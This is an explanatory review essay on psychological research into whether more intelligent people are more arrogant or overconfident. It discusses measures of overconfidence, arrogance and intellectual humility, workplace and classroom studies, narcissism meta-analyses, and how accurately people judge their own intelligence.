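# Are Intelligent People More Arrogant? Evidence on Ability, Expertise, Overconfidence and Dogmatism

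## What do intelligence, overconfidence, arrogance and dogmatism mean, and how are they measured?

People often call the clever, the highly educated and the technically trained arrogant. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on this, but it is scattered because "arrogant" covers at least four failings. A person may treat others as inferior or overestimate their own ability. They may be too sure of a particular fact or forecast, such as the length of a river or the date a project will finish. Or they may refuse to reconsider when the evidence turns against them. A person can have one of these failings without the others. For example, a shy chess player may privately overrate her game but never belittle anyone, and a rude surgeon may know accurately what percentage of his patients recover. So "smart people are arrogant" is several claims, and evidence for one does not establish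 the others.

"Smart" is just as loose a term, since it can refer to intelligence, schooling or expertise. These tend to go together, but a physicist with thirty years in the laboratory differs from a quick-witted student in age, training, status and how often people ask for her opinion. Any of these differences might make a person more arrogant, even if intelligence does not.

### Ability tests and correlations

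Cognitive ability, or measured intelligence, is what standard tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning measure. *Acting Superior But Actually Inferior?* (Johnson, Silverman and colleagues, 2010), a set of studies of arrogance at work, used a typical test, which allowed 18 minutes for 40 verbal questions, then 10 minutes for 20 numerical questions, and added the two scores. Other tests use no words. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a visual pattern.

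Such tests don't measure specialised knowledge, creativity or judgement in messy situations. They also don't show whether people know how good they are, so researchers have to ask separately about self-assessed intelligence, a person's own estimate of how intelligent they are. Short tests are also noisy. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) gave 138 people the same ten matrix puzzles twice, ten months apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at only .55.

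That figure is a correlation coefficient, the statistic used in most of the evidence about intelligence and arrogance. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures plotted against each other form a rising straight line; at −1, they form a falling one; at 0, they have no straight-line relation. The values in between can be illustrated with 100 people who score above the median on an ability test, assuming that ability and arrogance both follow the usual bell curve. If the two traits are unrelated, about 50 of the 100 will also be above the median for arrogance. With a correlation of .1 the number is about 53, with .3 about 60, and with .5 about 67, which still leaves about a third of the able people below the median for arrogance.

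Researchers disagree about how to describe the size of a correlation. Li and colleagues list earlier authorities who describe a correlation of .3 between personality measures as anything from weak to moderate. Sample size matters more than the label. If a study of 32 people finds a correlation of .3, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to almost .6. With 172 people, the range narrows to roughly .16 to .43. No correlation shows by itself which variable caused the other.

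### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence means having more confidence than the facts justify, and researchers have compared confidence with different facts. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts this research by three kinds of overconfidence, which I'll illustrate with an invented quiz-taker, Dana.

Overestimation is an inflated view of one's own performance. Dana, for example, answers ten questions, gets five right and thinks she got seven. Overplacement is an inflated view of one's rank relative to others. Dana's score puts her exactly in the middle of the group, but she ranks herself in the top fifth. Overprecision is being more certain that one's beliefs are accurate than their accuracy warrants. Dana then faces ten questions with numerical answers, and for each she gives a low and a high figure that she is 90% sure enclose the truth. About nine of her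 ranges should contain the right answer, but only five do.

Moore and Healy found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Many researchers had assumed that all three have the same cause. To test this, Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some moderately difficult and some very hard. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

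| Quiz | Average score | Average overestimation | Average overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but wrongly thought others had done better. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but wrongly thought they had done better than others. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement (overrating one's performance relative to others) correlated at −.64.

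Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when guessing about others. Suppose Dana expects a score of 5 on a very hard quiz, but she and everyone else score 1. She has a vague sense that it went badly and guesses 2 for herself. She knows less about the others, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, at 3. She has overestimated her own score while ranking herself below average.

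This matters when comparing more and less able people, because the same quiz is easy for one group and hard for the other. The problem contributes to the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, raise the related concern that the usual measures of overconfidence depend on how well a person did on the task, and so partly reflect ability. For example, someone who scores ten out of ten cannot overestimate their score.

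The most common method has another flaw. Researchers ask a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how sure the person is of the answer, from 50% to 100%. Moore and Healy point out that researchers cannot then tell overestimation from overprecision, because too high a figure counts as both overestimation of one's performance and overprecision about the fact.

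### Calibration, hit rate and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are right. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person says with 70% confidence are true. For ranges like Dana's, the share that are right is called the hit rate, and a range is right if it contains the true value. Dana's hit rate is 50%, although she stated 90% confidence.

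Dana is not unusual. Moore and Healy cite earlier work in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. Their own participants did better when guessing quiz scores. Ranges held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time. The rate was 55.1% when people guessed before seeing the quiz and 85.6% just after they had taken it. A hit rate therefore depends on how much people know about what they are guessing as well as how overconfident they are, so one study's figure does not readily apply to another's questions.

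The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave each statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Dana gave each of her ten ranges a 0.9 chance of containing the truth. Each of her five hits contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of her five misses contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average is 0.41. If she had given each range a 0.5 chance, she would have scored 0.25. If she had kept her 0.9 estimates and nine of the ten ranges had contained the truth, she would have scored 0.09.

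Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means that people get the best expected result by reporting their real beliefs, which is why Moore and Healy paid their participants by a rule of the same family. A participant who put all their confidence on the correct score earned $2, while one who put it all on a wrong score earned nothing.

People can be poorly calibrated and still be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. For example, someone who gets half the answers right might say they are "95% sure" whenever they are right and "75% sure" whenever they are wrong. Their average confidence of 85% is far above their 50% accuracy, but their confidence is always higher when they are right.

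### Is there such a thing as an overconfident person?

Specialists dispute the everyday assumption that overconfidence is a general trait. Li and colleagues had 381 baseball fans predict the results of games, solve matrix puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. If overconfidence were a trait, those who overestimated themselves on one task should have done so on the others. The average correlation between tasks was .12 for overestimation and .10 for overplacement. For overprecision it was .68, which suggests a trait, but that result came from a single format, in which participants moved sliders to show how widely they thought other people's scores would spread. In a later study the team measured certainty in several ways, including a rating, a cash bet and a range, and these correlated at only about .11 on average.

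Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. But when they analysed many measures together, using methods from personality research, they found a common tendency that underlies all three forms of overconfidence and is stable over time. The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do, because a weak tendency that barely shows on any one task can show up clearly across many. On either view, a single quiz is weak evidence of how overconfident someone is in general.

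### Arrogance and its neighbours

Johnson and colleagues define arrogance as behaviour that conveys an exaggerated sense of superiority, often by disparaging others. To build a questionnaire, they asked employees to describe arrogant colleagues and collected examples such as attacking people instead of issues, or wanting to be in charge without the know-how.

On this definition, confidence differs from arrogance because it is justified. Their example is Muhammad Ali, whose confidence in his prime was justified because he kept winning. He would have been arrogant had he belittled others and called himself the greatest while losing. The distinction is sensible, but if arrogance requires exaggeration, people who really are superior have less room to be arrogant, and the definition partly answers the question about intelligence. Onlookers also use the word more loosely. Johnson and colleagues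 cite a study by Hareli and Weiner in which people seemed arrogant when they credited their success to a lasting inner quality such as high intelligence, regardless of how successful they actually were. A clever person who truthfully says she did well because she is clever may therefore still seem arrogant.

Some researchers define arrogance more broadly. *Foundations of Arrogance* (Cowan, Adams and colleagues, 2019) proposes three types (individual, comparative and antagonistic) and six components, starting with imperfect knowledge and an unrealistic assessment of it. This definition treats overconfidence as part of arrogance, but a test of the popular claim has to keep the two separate.

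Narcissism is broader than arrogance. It includes vanity and fantasies of grandeur, which a person can indulge alone, whereas arrogance requires an audience. *Evidence for arrogance* notes that arrogant behaviour is one of nine symptoms in the clinical definition of narcissistic disorder.

Dogmatism is holding beliefs as certain and being unwilling to revise them. *Developing intellectual humility* (Musholt, Ronfard and colleagues, 2026) attributes arrogance to overvaluing oneself and dogmatism to undervaluing what others have to offer. Someone who is courteous but never changes his mind is dogmatic without being arrogant. According to *Evidence for arrogance*, a stubborn person resists change as such, while an arrogant one dismisses an opinion to protect or raise their own standing. The two can look the same to an observer. Myside bias, judging evidence more favourably when it supports one's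 existing view, is also distinct, since people can show it while sincerely trying to be fair.

### Asking, rating and watching

The simplest way to measure these traits is to ask people about themselves. Li and colleagues, for example, measured open-mindedness partly by whether people agreed that one should consider evidence against one's own opinions, but people can endorse that principle without practising it. The problem is worse for humility, because humble people may understate their humility and arrogant people may boast of it. Meagher and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, found in both of their studies that people who called themselves intellectually humble also tended to rate themselves too favourably. Comparison groups also distort the answers. A mathematician who works among mathematicians may report that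 she is quite ordinary.

Asking colleagues to rate a person's arrogance avoids self-flattery, provided the colleagues know the person well enough. Meagher and colleagues found that strangers who rated one another after a set of joint tasks did not agree on who was humble or arrogant, but classmates who had worked together for months did. Johnson and colleagues collected ratings of 82 employees from people who had known them for about seven years on average. The employees' ratings of their own arrogance correlated at only .13 with their supervisors' ratings and .19 with their peers'. Peers' and supervisors' ratings correlated at .45. Supervisors' and subordinates' ratings correlated at just .23, perhaps because arrogant people behave better in front of their supervisors. Colleagues' ratings can also be biased, because a rater who dislikes or envies someone may mark them down on everything.

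Researchers can also observe behaviour. They can code how someone treats opponents in a discussion, check whether they change an answer after good advice, or measure overclaiming by slipping invented terms into a list and seeing who claims to know them. Behaviour is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but a test usually covers only one occasion and one kind of act. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* compared the two approaches and found almost no correlation (−.07 to .05) between humility coded from a group discussion and scores on four questionnaire scales of intellectual humility. The questionnaires may capture self-image, or one discussion may be too small a sample of a person's conduct. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, and Musholt and colleagues cite other studies in which self-reported humility is associated with peers'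 reports and with seeking out information.

### The dispute over intellectual humility

Most researchers would accept that intellectual humility involves recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited, but they disagree about what else it includes. *Clarifying the content of intellectual humility*, a systematic review, found 18 definitions and 20 measures. Some scales cover only a person's private awareness of their limits, while others add respect for other people's views, or behaviour such as admitting mistakes. Two people with quite different habits can get the same total score.

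Philosophers also disagree about what humility is. *Too humble for words* (Levy, 2023) surveys the rival accounts. On one account, humble people hold each belief with the confidence that the evidence supports. Roberts and Wood think humble people care unusually little about their status. Driver takes humility to mean underestimating one's abilities, Whitcomb and colleagues take it to mean owning one's limitations, and Priest takes it to be a matter of respecting other people as thinkers. Levy argues that more humility isn't always better, because it can lead people to drop beliefs they were entitled to hold on the word of experts.

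The choice between these accounts affects whether clever people can count as humble. Consider a physicist who is the best in her department and knows it. She has judged herself correctly, so she meets the standard of the account based on well-founded confidence. She fails on Driver's account because she does not underestimate herself. On Roberts and Wood's account, it depends on how much she cares about being the best.

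## Are more intelligent people more arrogant?

Two studies come close to testing the popular claim directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, employees who scored lower on an ability test described themselves as more arrogant, while in the other, students who described themselves as more arrogant got better grades. Neither pattern appears clearly when other people rate their arrogance. In much larger collections of studies, the correlation between intelligence and narcissism, a related trait, is close to zero.

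### Employees who took an ability test

Johnson and colleagues' arrogance questionnaire has 26 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some describe bad conduct, such as belittling employees in public or glaring at people to make them uncomfortable. Another 14 describe good conduct, such as welcoming constructive feedback, and are scored in reverse.

The team gave this questionnaire and a timed test of verbal and numerical ability to 172 working people, whose average age was 27. Self-rated arrogance had a correlation of −.57 with the total test score. With a correlation of that size, about 31 of every 100 people with above-median ability would also be above the median for arrogance.

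That correlation is suspiciously large. The verbal and numerical halves of the ability test correlated at .54. The arrogance questionnaire correlated with the numerical half at −.54, so 26 statements about conduct at work predicted numerical ability as well as the verbal half did. Arrogance may really be that closely related to low ability, but something else, such as careless answering, may have raised people's arrogance scores and lowered their test scores.

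The average self-rating was 2.22, with a standard deviation of only .35, so very few people can have scored above the midpoint of 3. The study therefore mostly compared people who firmly denied being arrogant with people who denied it less firmly. Someone who ticked boxes at random would have scored near 3 and looked like one of the most arrogant people in the sample, and the same inattention would have lowered their score on a timed test. Weak readers might also have misread the reversed statements, such as the one about *not* seeing oneself as too important for some tasks. This is conjecture, but ratings by other people would not have the same flaw.

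Johnson and colleagues had such ratings for an earlier sample of 32 managers at one company, who took the same ability test.

| Who rated the manager's arrogance | Correlation with the manager's ability score |
|---|---|
| The manager | −.47 |
| Supervisors | −.02 |
| Peers | .03 |
| Direct reports (people the manager supervises) | −.28 |

The strong link appears only in the managers' ratings of themselves. The paper marks the −.28 correlation for direct reports' ratings as statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce it. But with 32 managers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

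Johnson and colleagues showed only that people with lower test scores describe themselves as more arrogant, not that they are more arrogant to work with. Later writers have blurred this difference. *Evidence for arrogance*, for example, describes the study as showing that employees rated their less intelligent co-workers as more arrogant, although the peers' ratings had no such pattern.

The colleagues' ratings don't rule out a link either. In a sample this small, a correlation of .03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.32 to .37. Direct reports may also be the best judges of arrogance, if arrogant managers behave better in front of their supervisors. The managers' own ratings agreed more closely with those of their direct reports (.35) than with those of peers or supervisors. So less able managers may really have been somewhat more arrogant, but there is no evidence in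 the data that more able managers were.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that low ability goes with arrogance because some people act superior to make up for feeling inadequate. They found that self-rated arrogance correlated negatively with self-esteem (−.39). But self-esteem correlated with ability at only .18, so it can explain only a small part of the −.57 correlation between arrogance and ability.

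### Students who got better grades

Meagher and colleagues studied 103 students on upper-level psychology courses who worked in teams of four to six for a semester, then rated themselves and their teammates. Three items measured intellectual arrogance: being arrogant, being closed-minded and believing one's own ideas superior to other people's. Self-rated arrogance correlated at .37 with grades for individual work. Baylor University publicized the result in a press release, *People with Higher ‘Intellectual Arrogance’ Get Better Grades, Baylor Study Finds* (2015), which opened by suggesting that know-it-alls "may be on to something".

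The .37 is the researchers' estimate of what the correlation would have been if their short questionnaire had contained no random error, so it is larger than the correlation they observed. They also had no ability test, and grades depend on effort and interest as well as intelligence.

The timing matters more, because the students had spent the semester taking tests alone and then retaking them with their team, so they had seen whose answers tended to be right. A student who was usually right could truthfully agree that her ideas were better than her teammates'. Meagher and colleagues make much the same point, and one of them, Wade Rowatt, suggested in the press release that such students "know what they know". By Johnson and colleagues' definition, a student whose high opinion of her ideas is correct isn't arrogant, however she answers a questionnaire.

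The three items also seem to have meant different things in different settings. When 120 students who had just met answered the same questionnaire, those who called themselves arrogant rated their own competence lower (−.30), as if admitting a fault. Among the classmates, those who called themselves arrogant rated their competence higher (.41).

The teammates' ratings of intellectual humility had almost no correlation with individual grades (.02), and they treated humility and arrogance as almost exact opposites (−.98). Yet the people they rated as arrogant also tended to get high ratings for competence, a mixture of intelligence, mathematical skill, verbal skill and public speaking (.60). Teams also saw these people as dominant and outgoing, so perhaps forceful talkers struck their teammates as both clever and arrogant. This is one small study, but it suggests how people could come to believe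 that arrogance and intelligence go together even when there is no such link in their classmates' grades.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Johnson and colleagues asked employees mainly about how they treated others, while Meagher and colleagues asked students partly about how good their ideas were. An able person could think highly of her own ideas and still listen politely. The samples also differed. The employees held a broad range of jobs, but the students had all reached advanced courses, so their grades compared them only with other advanced students.

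### Narcissism and the other "dark" traits

Studies of the "dark triad" have larger samples. The triad comprises the unpleasant traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating approach to other people) and psychopathy. Psychologists had reasons to expect a link with intelligence in either direction. Clever people might manipulate others more because it takes skill, or less clever people might turn to manipulation to compensate for their lower intelligence.

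O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues tested both ideas in a 2013 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Across 48 independent samples, they found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the three traits, with average correlations from −.05 to .03. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies and found a range of −.06 to .08. Even at .08, only about 53 of 100 people with above-median ability would score above the median on the dark trait.

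More recently, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) got a different result in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, published through Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online self-assessment tools. Among 701 people, IQ correlated at −.20 with narcissism and −.02 with Machiavellianism. They measured sadism instead of psychopathy, which most researchers measure, and it correlated with IQ at −.24.

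In a sample of 701 people, a correlation of −.20 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Erceg and colleagues say they don't know why their results differ from the two meta-analyses, but they note that the individual studies in both varied widely and that some found links as strong as theirs. An average near zero can therefore hide real links in particular groups or on particular questionnaires. Still, the evidence points to either no link or a modest negative one. With a correlation of −.20, about 44 of 100 people with above-median ability would be above the median for narcissism.

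The evidence on narcissism applies to arrogance only indirectly. Johnson and colleagues gave their arrogance scale and a standard narcissism questionnaire to 421 working students and 335 full-time employees, and arrogance correlated only weakly with the part of the questionnaire about superiority (.22 and .14). Nearly all the evidence on narcissism also comes from self-ratings, which was the main weakness of the workplace study.

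Some researchers divide narcissism into narcissistic admiration, which is building oneself up, and narcissistic rivalry, which is putting others down. Rivalry usually appears when something threatens a person's self-image, such as a failure or a colleague who outperforms them, and it is much closer to what Johnson and colleagues mean by arrogance. According to PsyPost's *Highly intelligent grandiose narcissists are less prone to narcissistic rivalry*, a news report on work by Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, rivalry may be stronger in narcissists with a history of failures. If so, intelligent narcissists might boast as much as others but belittle people less because they have fewer setbacks. That would fit a weak overall link between narcissism and intelligence alongside a negative link between intelligence and rudeness, but each step in this reasoning needs its own evidence.

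### Does humility go with ability?

If more intelligent people were more arrogant, we would expect them to score lower on intellectual humility, but there is little direct evidence on this. In the study by Meagher and colleagues, students' ratings of their own humility correlated at −.22 with their individual grades, which could easily be due to chance in a group that size. Their teammates' ratings of them correlated at .02 with grades. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues found in 2019 that people who score higher on intellectual humility have more general knowledge. This is evidence against the idea that knowledgeable people are less humble, though general knowledge depends on reading and curiosity as well as reasoning ability.

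Humble people may also understate their humility. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017) tried to word their statements to avoid this problem. Meagher and colleagues instead asked people directly whether they were "intellectually humble" and "arrogant".

Alfano and colleagues also found that intellectual humility has several parts, which may relate to ability in different ways. One part is open-mindedness, which includes admitting that someone else knows more. They call its opposite intellectual arrogance. Another part is modesty, which means caring little about one's intellectual reputation. A gifted student who badly wants to be thought brilliant but is glad to learn from a rival would score low on modesty and high on open-mindedness.

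Ratings by others have problems too. Cardiff University's *Am I Humble?* reports that self-ratings and peer ratings of intellectual humility seem to draw on quite different information. Teammates in the Baylor study, for example, barely separated humility from agreeableness (.98), so they could have rated a quiet, pleasant student as humble even if she never changed her mind.

### Telling people they are intelligent

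A reputation for intelligence might make people arrogant even if intelligence itself doesn't. Bright children hear for years that they are bright. Zajenkowski and Gignac (2021), in *Telling people they are intelligent correlates with the feeling of narcissistic uniqueness*, tested a short version of this experience. They told some of their 364 participants that their IQ was above average and others that it was below, and measured how intelligent the participants thought they were and how narcissistic they felt at that moment.

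People who heard they were above average raised their estimates of their own intelligence. They also scored higher on striving for uniqueness, a part of narcissistic admiration that covers feeling special, bragging about one's abilities and enjoying one's successes. Those who heard they were below average lowered their estimates and felt less narcissistic.

So praise for intelligence can make people feel a little more special, at least temporarily. The experiment concerned admiration, which is about building oneself up, so it doesn't show whether praise makes people look down on others. It also measured feelings soon after the feedback, and years of praise may have a different effect. Some people might get used to it, or it might lead them to schools and jobs where everyone else has been praised too. If praise made clever people lastingly narcissistic, and they receive much more of it, intelligence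 and narcissism should be positively correlated. The meta-analyses found almost no correlation, so any lasting effect must be small or offset by something else.

### When a confident claim sounds arrogant

Whether someone seems arrogant depends on the observer as well as the person observed. Hareli and Weiner (2000), in *Accounts for success as determinants of perceived arrogance and modesty*, ran three experiments with short stories and found that people seem arrogant when they credit a success to their intelligence. Intelligence may be awkward to mention because the speaker is claiming a lasting advantage that the listener can't acquire by trying harder.

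Telling the truth about one's ability may not make a person seem less arrogant. In *Honesty doesn't always pay*, Hareli, Weiner and Yee told university students the real reason for a character's success. Honesty made the character seem much less arrogant when they credited hard work, but not when they credited ability. *Evidence for arrogance* describes Hareli's work differently, as showing that a boast seems less arrogant when the boaster really has the ability. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both concern boasting, which may not be the main thing people have in mind when they call someone arrogant. In a survey from the same paper, 256 people were asked which behaviours make someone seem arrogant, and 58% of the answers mentioned being dismissive while 38% mentioned boasting.

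For that reason, Maxim Milyavsky and three colleagues built the experiments in *Evidence for arrogance* around people who reject advice. In the first, 119 people read about Jamie, who is building a robot for a contest. A friend recommends a better power supply, and in every version of the story Jamie replies that the one he has is perfect. Readers rated his arrogance from 1 to 7. The average was 4.87 when Jamie knew less about robotics than his friend, 4.00 when they both knew a lot, and 2.87 when Jamie knew more.

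Being right helped too. In a second experiment, the average rating was 4.51 if the contest judges later agreed with the friend and 2.91 if they gave the adviser's critic first prize. In another experiment, readers chose one word to describe Jamie's behaviour. When they weren't told the result, 71% called him arrogant if he was the less expert of the two. If he was the more expert, 14% called him arrogant and 69% confident. When the expert Jamie turned out to be wrong, 46% called him arrogant.

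Rudeness removed most of this protection. In another experiment, readers were told about a surgeon who rejected a suggestion about where to cut. When he calmly said he thought the incision lines were fine, readers rated his arrogance 3.32 if the suggestion came from the patient's mother and 4.79 if it came from the chief surgeon. When he first said "You don't know what you are talking about", the ratings were 5.50 and 5.72, a difference that could be due to chance. In a similar story about an advertising designer, turning out to be right did not significantly help someone who had been rude. So success may excuse less than Johnson and colleagues assumed when they argued that Muhammad Ali's boasts weren't arrogant while he kept winning.

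The team asked another 101 people what they thought would matter, and these people overestimated the importance of expertise compared with manner and results. Experts who share this belief may expect people to forgive their rudeness because of their knowledge. That could lead experts to behave arrogantly, but the experiments did not test whether they do. All the scenes were brief and fictional, and they varied a character's expertise, which is different from intelligence.

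These results make the workplace evidence harder to interpret. If colleagues excuse a curt refusal from someone who is usually right, they will rate able people as less arrogant than less able people who behave the same way. The correlations for supervisors and peers could then be near zero even if able managers dismiss advice slightly more often. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often, and how politely, people of different ability reject good advice, instead of asking colleagues for an overall impression.

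### How the stereotype could arise

One possible reason many people believe in this link, despite how weak it is, is that they notice only some clever people. The argument below is not a research finding, and its numbers are invented.

If one in five people were arrogant, whether clever or not, a group of 100 exceptionally clever people would include 20 who were arrogant and 80 who were modest. Suppose also that arrogant people promote themselves more, so the public hears about half of the arrogant clever people but only a tenth of the modest ones. The public would then know of 10 arrogant clever people and 8 modest ones. More than half of the well-known clever people would be arrogant, even though only one in five of all clever people was.

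People meet their neighbours and co-workers whether or not those people promote themselves, and find that about one in five is arrogant. Famous clever people have been selected for self-promotion, so comparing them with these acquaintances makes cleverness misleadingly look like the cause of arrogance.

The argument depends on that comparison. Among famous people alone, the pattern could be reversed. If people can become famous through either great talent or relentless self-promotion, those who rely on self-promotion will need less talent, so the most arrogant celebrities may tend to be less gifted.

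Some people also work hard to be noticed for their intelligence. *Why Do Narcissists Care So Much About Intelligence?*, a review of the research, concludes that grandiose narcissists are extremely motivated to appear intelligent and tend to overestimate their own intelligence. Observers who believe them will count them as both clever and arrogant, even if their test scores are average. Studies that test the intelligence of people who weren't selected for their fame avoid both errors, which may be one reason they find so little connection between intelligence and arrogance.

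## How well do people judge their own intelligence, and who overrates it?

Clever people might think too highly of themselves even if they treat others no worse than anyone else does. Researchers check this by asking people to rate their own intelligence and comparing the ratings with their scores on an intelligence test.

### How closely self-estimates follow test scores

*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2012) pooled 154 results from 41 published studies and found an average correlation of .33 between self-assessed and measured intelligence. *You (don’t) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021) updated that work with 242 results covering 54,566 people and found an average of .31.

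When Patzl corrected for random error in the self-ratings and tests, the figure rose to .39. Some statisticians object to such corrections because the result describes what researchers would find with perfect measures, not what they did find. Both figures are useful, since the .31 describes how well one answer matches one test score, while the .39 estimates how well people's settled view of themselves matches their real ability. But the correction depends on knowing how much error each measure contains, and many studies don't report it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), the published successor to the thesis, had to fill in the missing error values for 178 self-ratings.

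The 2024 analysis of 278 results found an uncorrected correlation of .30. The team also recalculated it in 4,980 ways, varying which people and abilities they included and whether they corrected for error. The correlation averaged .32 across these versions and was positive and statistically significant in 96% of them. Three of nine checks suggested that some weak results had gone unpublished, though probably too few to change the figure much.

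Individual studies can still find lower correlations. In Furnham and Semmelink's *Self-assessed intelligence is a self-esteem variable, not a test proxy measure*, people rated their intelligence from 1 to 100. Among the 199 who also took an ability test, the correlation between ratings and scores was only .12, which could be due to chance. The researchers aren't sure why it was so low, but they suspect the test, because it mainly measured speed of thinking, which may not be what people have in mind when they rate their intelligence.

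### What .31 means for a very able person

People with an IQ of 130 are two standard deviations above average on the usual scale and outscore about 98% of the population. If self-estimates and test scores both follow the bell curve and correlate at .31, these people's self-estimates will average 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 standard deviations above the population's average self-estimate, which is higher than only about 73% of people's self-estimates. About a quarter of the group will rate themselves lower than the average person does. With the corrected correlation of .39, the 73% rises to 78% and the quarter falls to a fifth.

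This doesn't prove that very able people underestimate themselves. Zell and Krizan (2014) point out in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* that a correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If everyone added 20 points to their self-estimate, the correlation would stay the same.

But people with an IQ of 130 will overrate themselves on average only if general inflation is large. If self-estimates are as spread out as test scores, these people will claim about 9 points more than the average person does (0.62 × 15). Their average claim will then exceed 130 only if the average person claims an IQ of more than about 121, which would be 21 points too high. The same arithmetic makes low scorers look overconfident. This example of regression to the mean is central to the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect.

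The same calculation can also predict IQ from self-estimates. People whose self-estimates are two standard deviations above the mean will have an average IQ of about 109. Only about 7% of them will score 130 or more, and about a quarter will score below 100. So someone with an extremely high opinion of their own intelligence is usually only a little cleverer than average, and isn't a good guide to how the cleverest people see themselves.

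### Which abilities people judge best

People judge their own intelligence about as accurately as they judge most of their other abilities. Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's views of their abilities with test results, grades, or the judgement of supervisors and coaches. The correlation averaged .29 but varied a good deal between abilities.

| Ability | Meta-analyses | Average correlation |
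|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | .63 |
| Academic ability | 7 | .33 |
| Intelligence | 1 | .33 |
| Sports ability | 2 | .31 |
| Vocational skills | 6 | .26 |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 |
| Memory | 1 | .15 |
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions | 1 | .09 |

The figure for intelligence is Freund and Kasten's, so it doesn't confirm their result independently.

Zell and Krizan think the main difference is feedback. Language learners soon discover whether other people understand them, but people who think they can spot a liar rarely find out whether they were right. Feedback could also explain why, in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, people judged their numerical ability more accurately than their verbal or spatial ability, since someone who splits a restaurant bill wrongly is likely to be told.

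Students' self-estimates also matched their scores better than those of the general population. This is surprising because students differ less in ability, and a narrower range normally lowers a correlation. Perhaps years of marks and tests give students a better idea of where they stand. If so, education should make self-estimates more accurate, although it could also raise them.

Taking a test doesn't seem to make people's self-ratings much more accurate. In the meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan compared, self-ratings made before the task correlated with performance at .27, and those made afterwards at .29. One reason may be that people interpret the experience to fit what they already believe. Zell and Krizan cite research in which people with a low opinion of themselves found a task harder than people with a high opinion of themselves did, even though both groups performed equally well.

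People also judged specific skills more accurately (.28) than broad abilities (.18). People can define a broad ability in a way that flatters them. A good swimmer who can't catch a ball may think of athleticism as mainly stamina, and a person with a large vocabulary can define intelligence as mainly verbal skill.

### Who overrates their intelligence?

To find out who overrates themselves, researchers have to take actual ability into account, because a group that gives high self-estimates may simply be more able.

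The evidence is clearest for narcissism. *I feel smart today!*, by Rogoza, Zajenkowski and colleagues, notes that more narcissistic people rate their own intelligence higher. They don't score higher on tests, so real ability can't explain the difference. *Look how smart I am!*, by Zajenkowski, Leniarska and Jonason, found inflated self-estimates only with narcissistic admiration, not with rivalry, the side of narcissism closer to arrogance.

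Extraverts overrate themselves too, at least among the older adults in *The Reliability and Validity of a Self-Report Measure of Cognitive Abilities*. The researchers converted self-ratings to an IQ scale and compared them with test results. The more extraverted half of the sample overestimated their acquired knowledge by about 7 points, while the less extraverted half underestimated their overall ability by about 5. People more open to new experiences overestimated their overall ability by about 7 points, and people higher in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distressed, underestimated it by up to 7.

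In the same sample, men overestimated their overall ability by about 6 points and women underestimated theirs by about as much. Other studies have also found that men rate themselves higher, but men do not always overestimate themselves. Furnham and Semmelink describe a 2025 study of 208 young adults in which women underestimated their spatial ability while men judged theirs about right.

Men and women are about equally good at judging how their intelligence compares with that of others of their own sex. In *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence*, self-estimates correlated with test scores at .33 for men and .26 for women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 2024 meta-analysis likewise found that neither sex nor neuroticism affected the correlation. Both seem to raise or lower people's self-estimates without making them much less informative. The evidence on neuroticism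 is weaker, though, because the researchers had only each sample's average neuroticism score, and those averages may have differed too little to reveal an effect.

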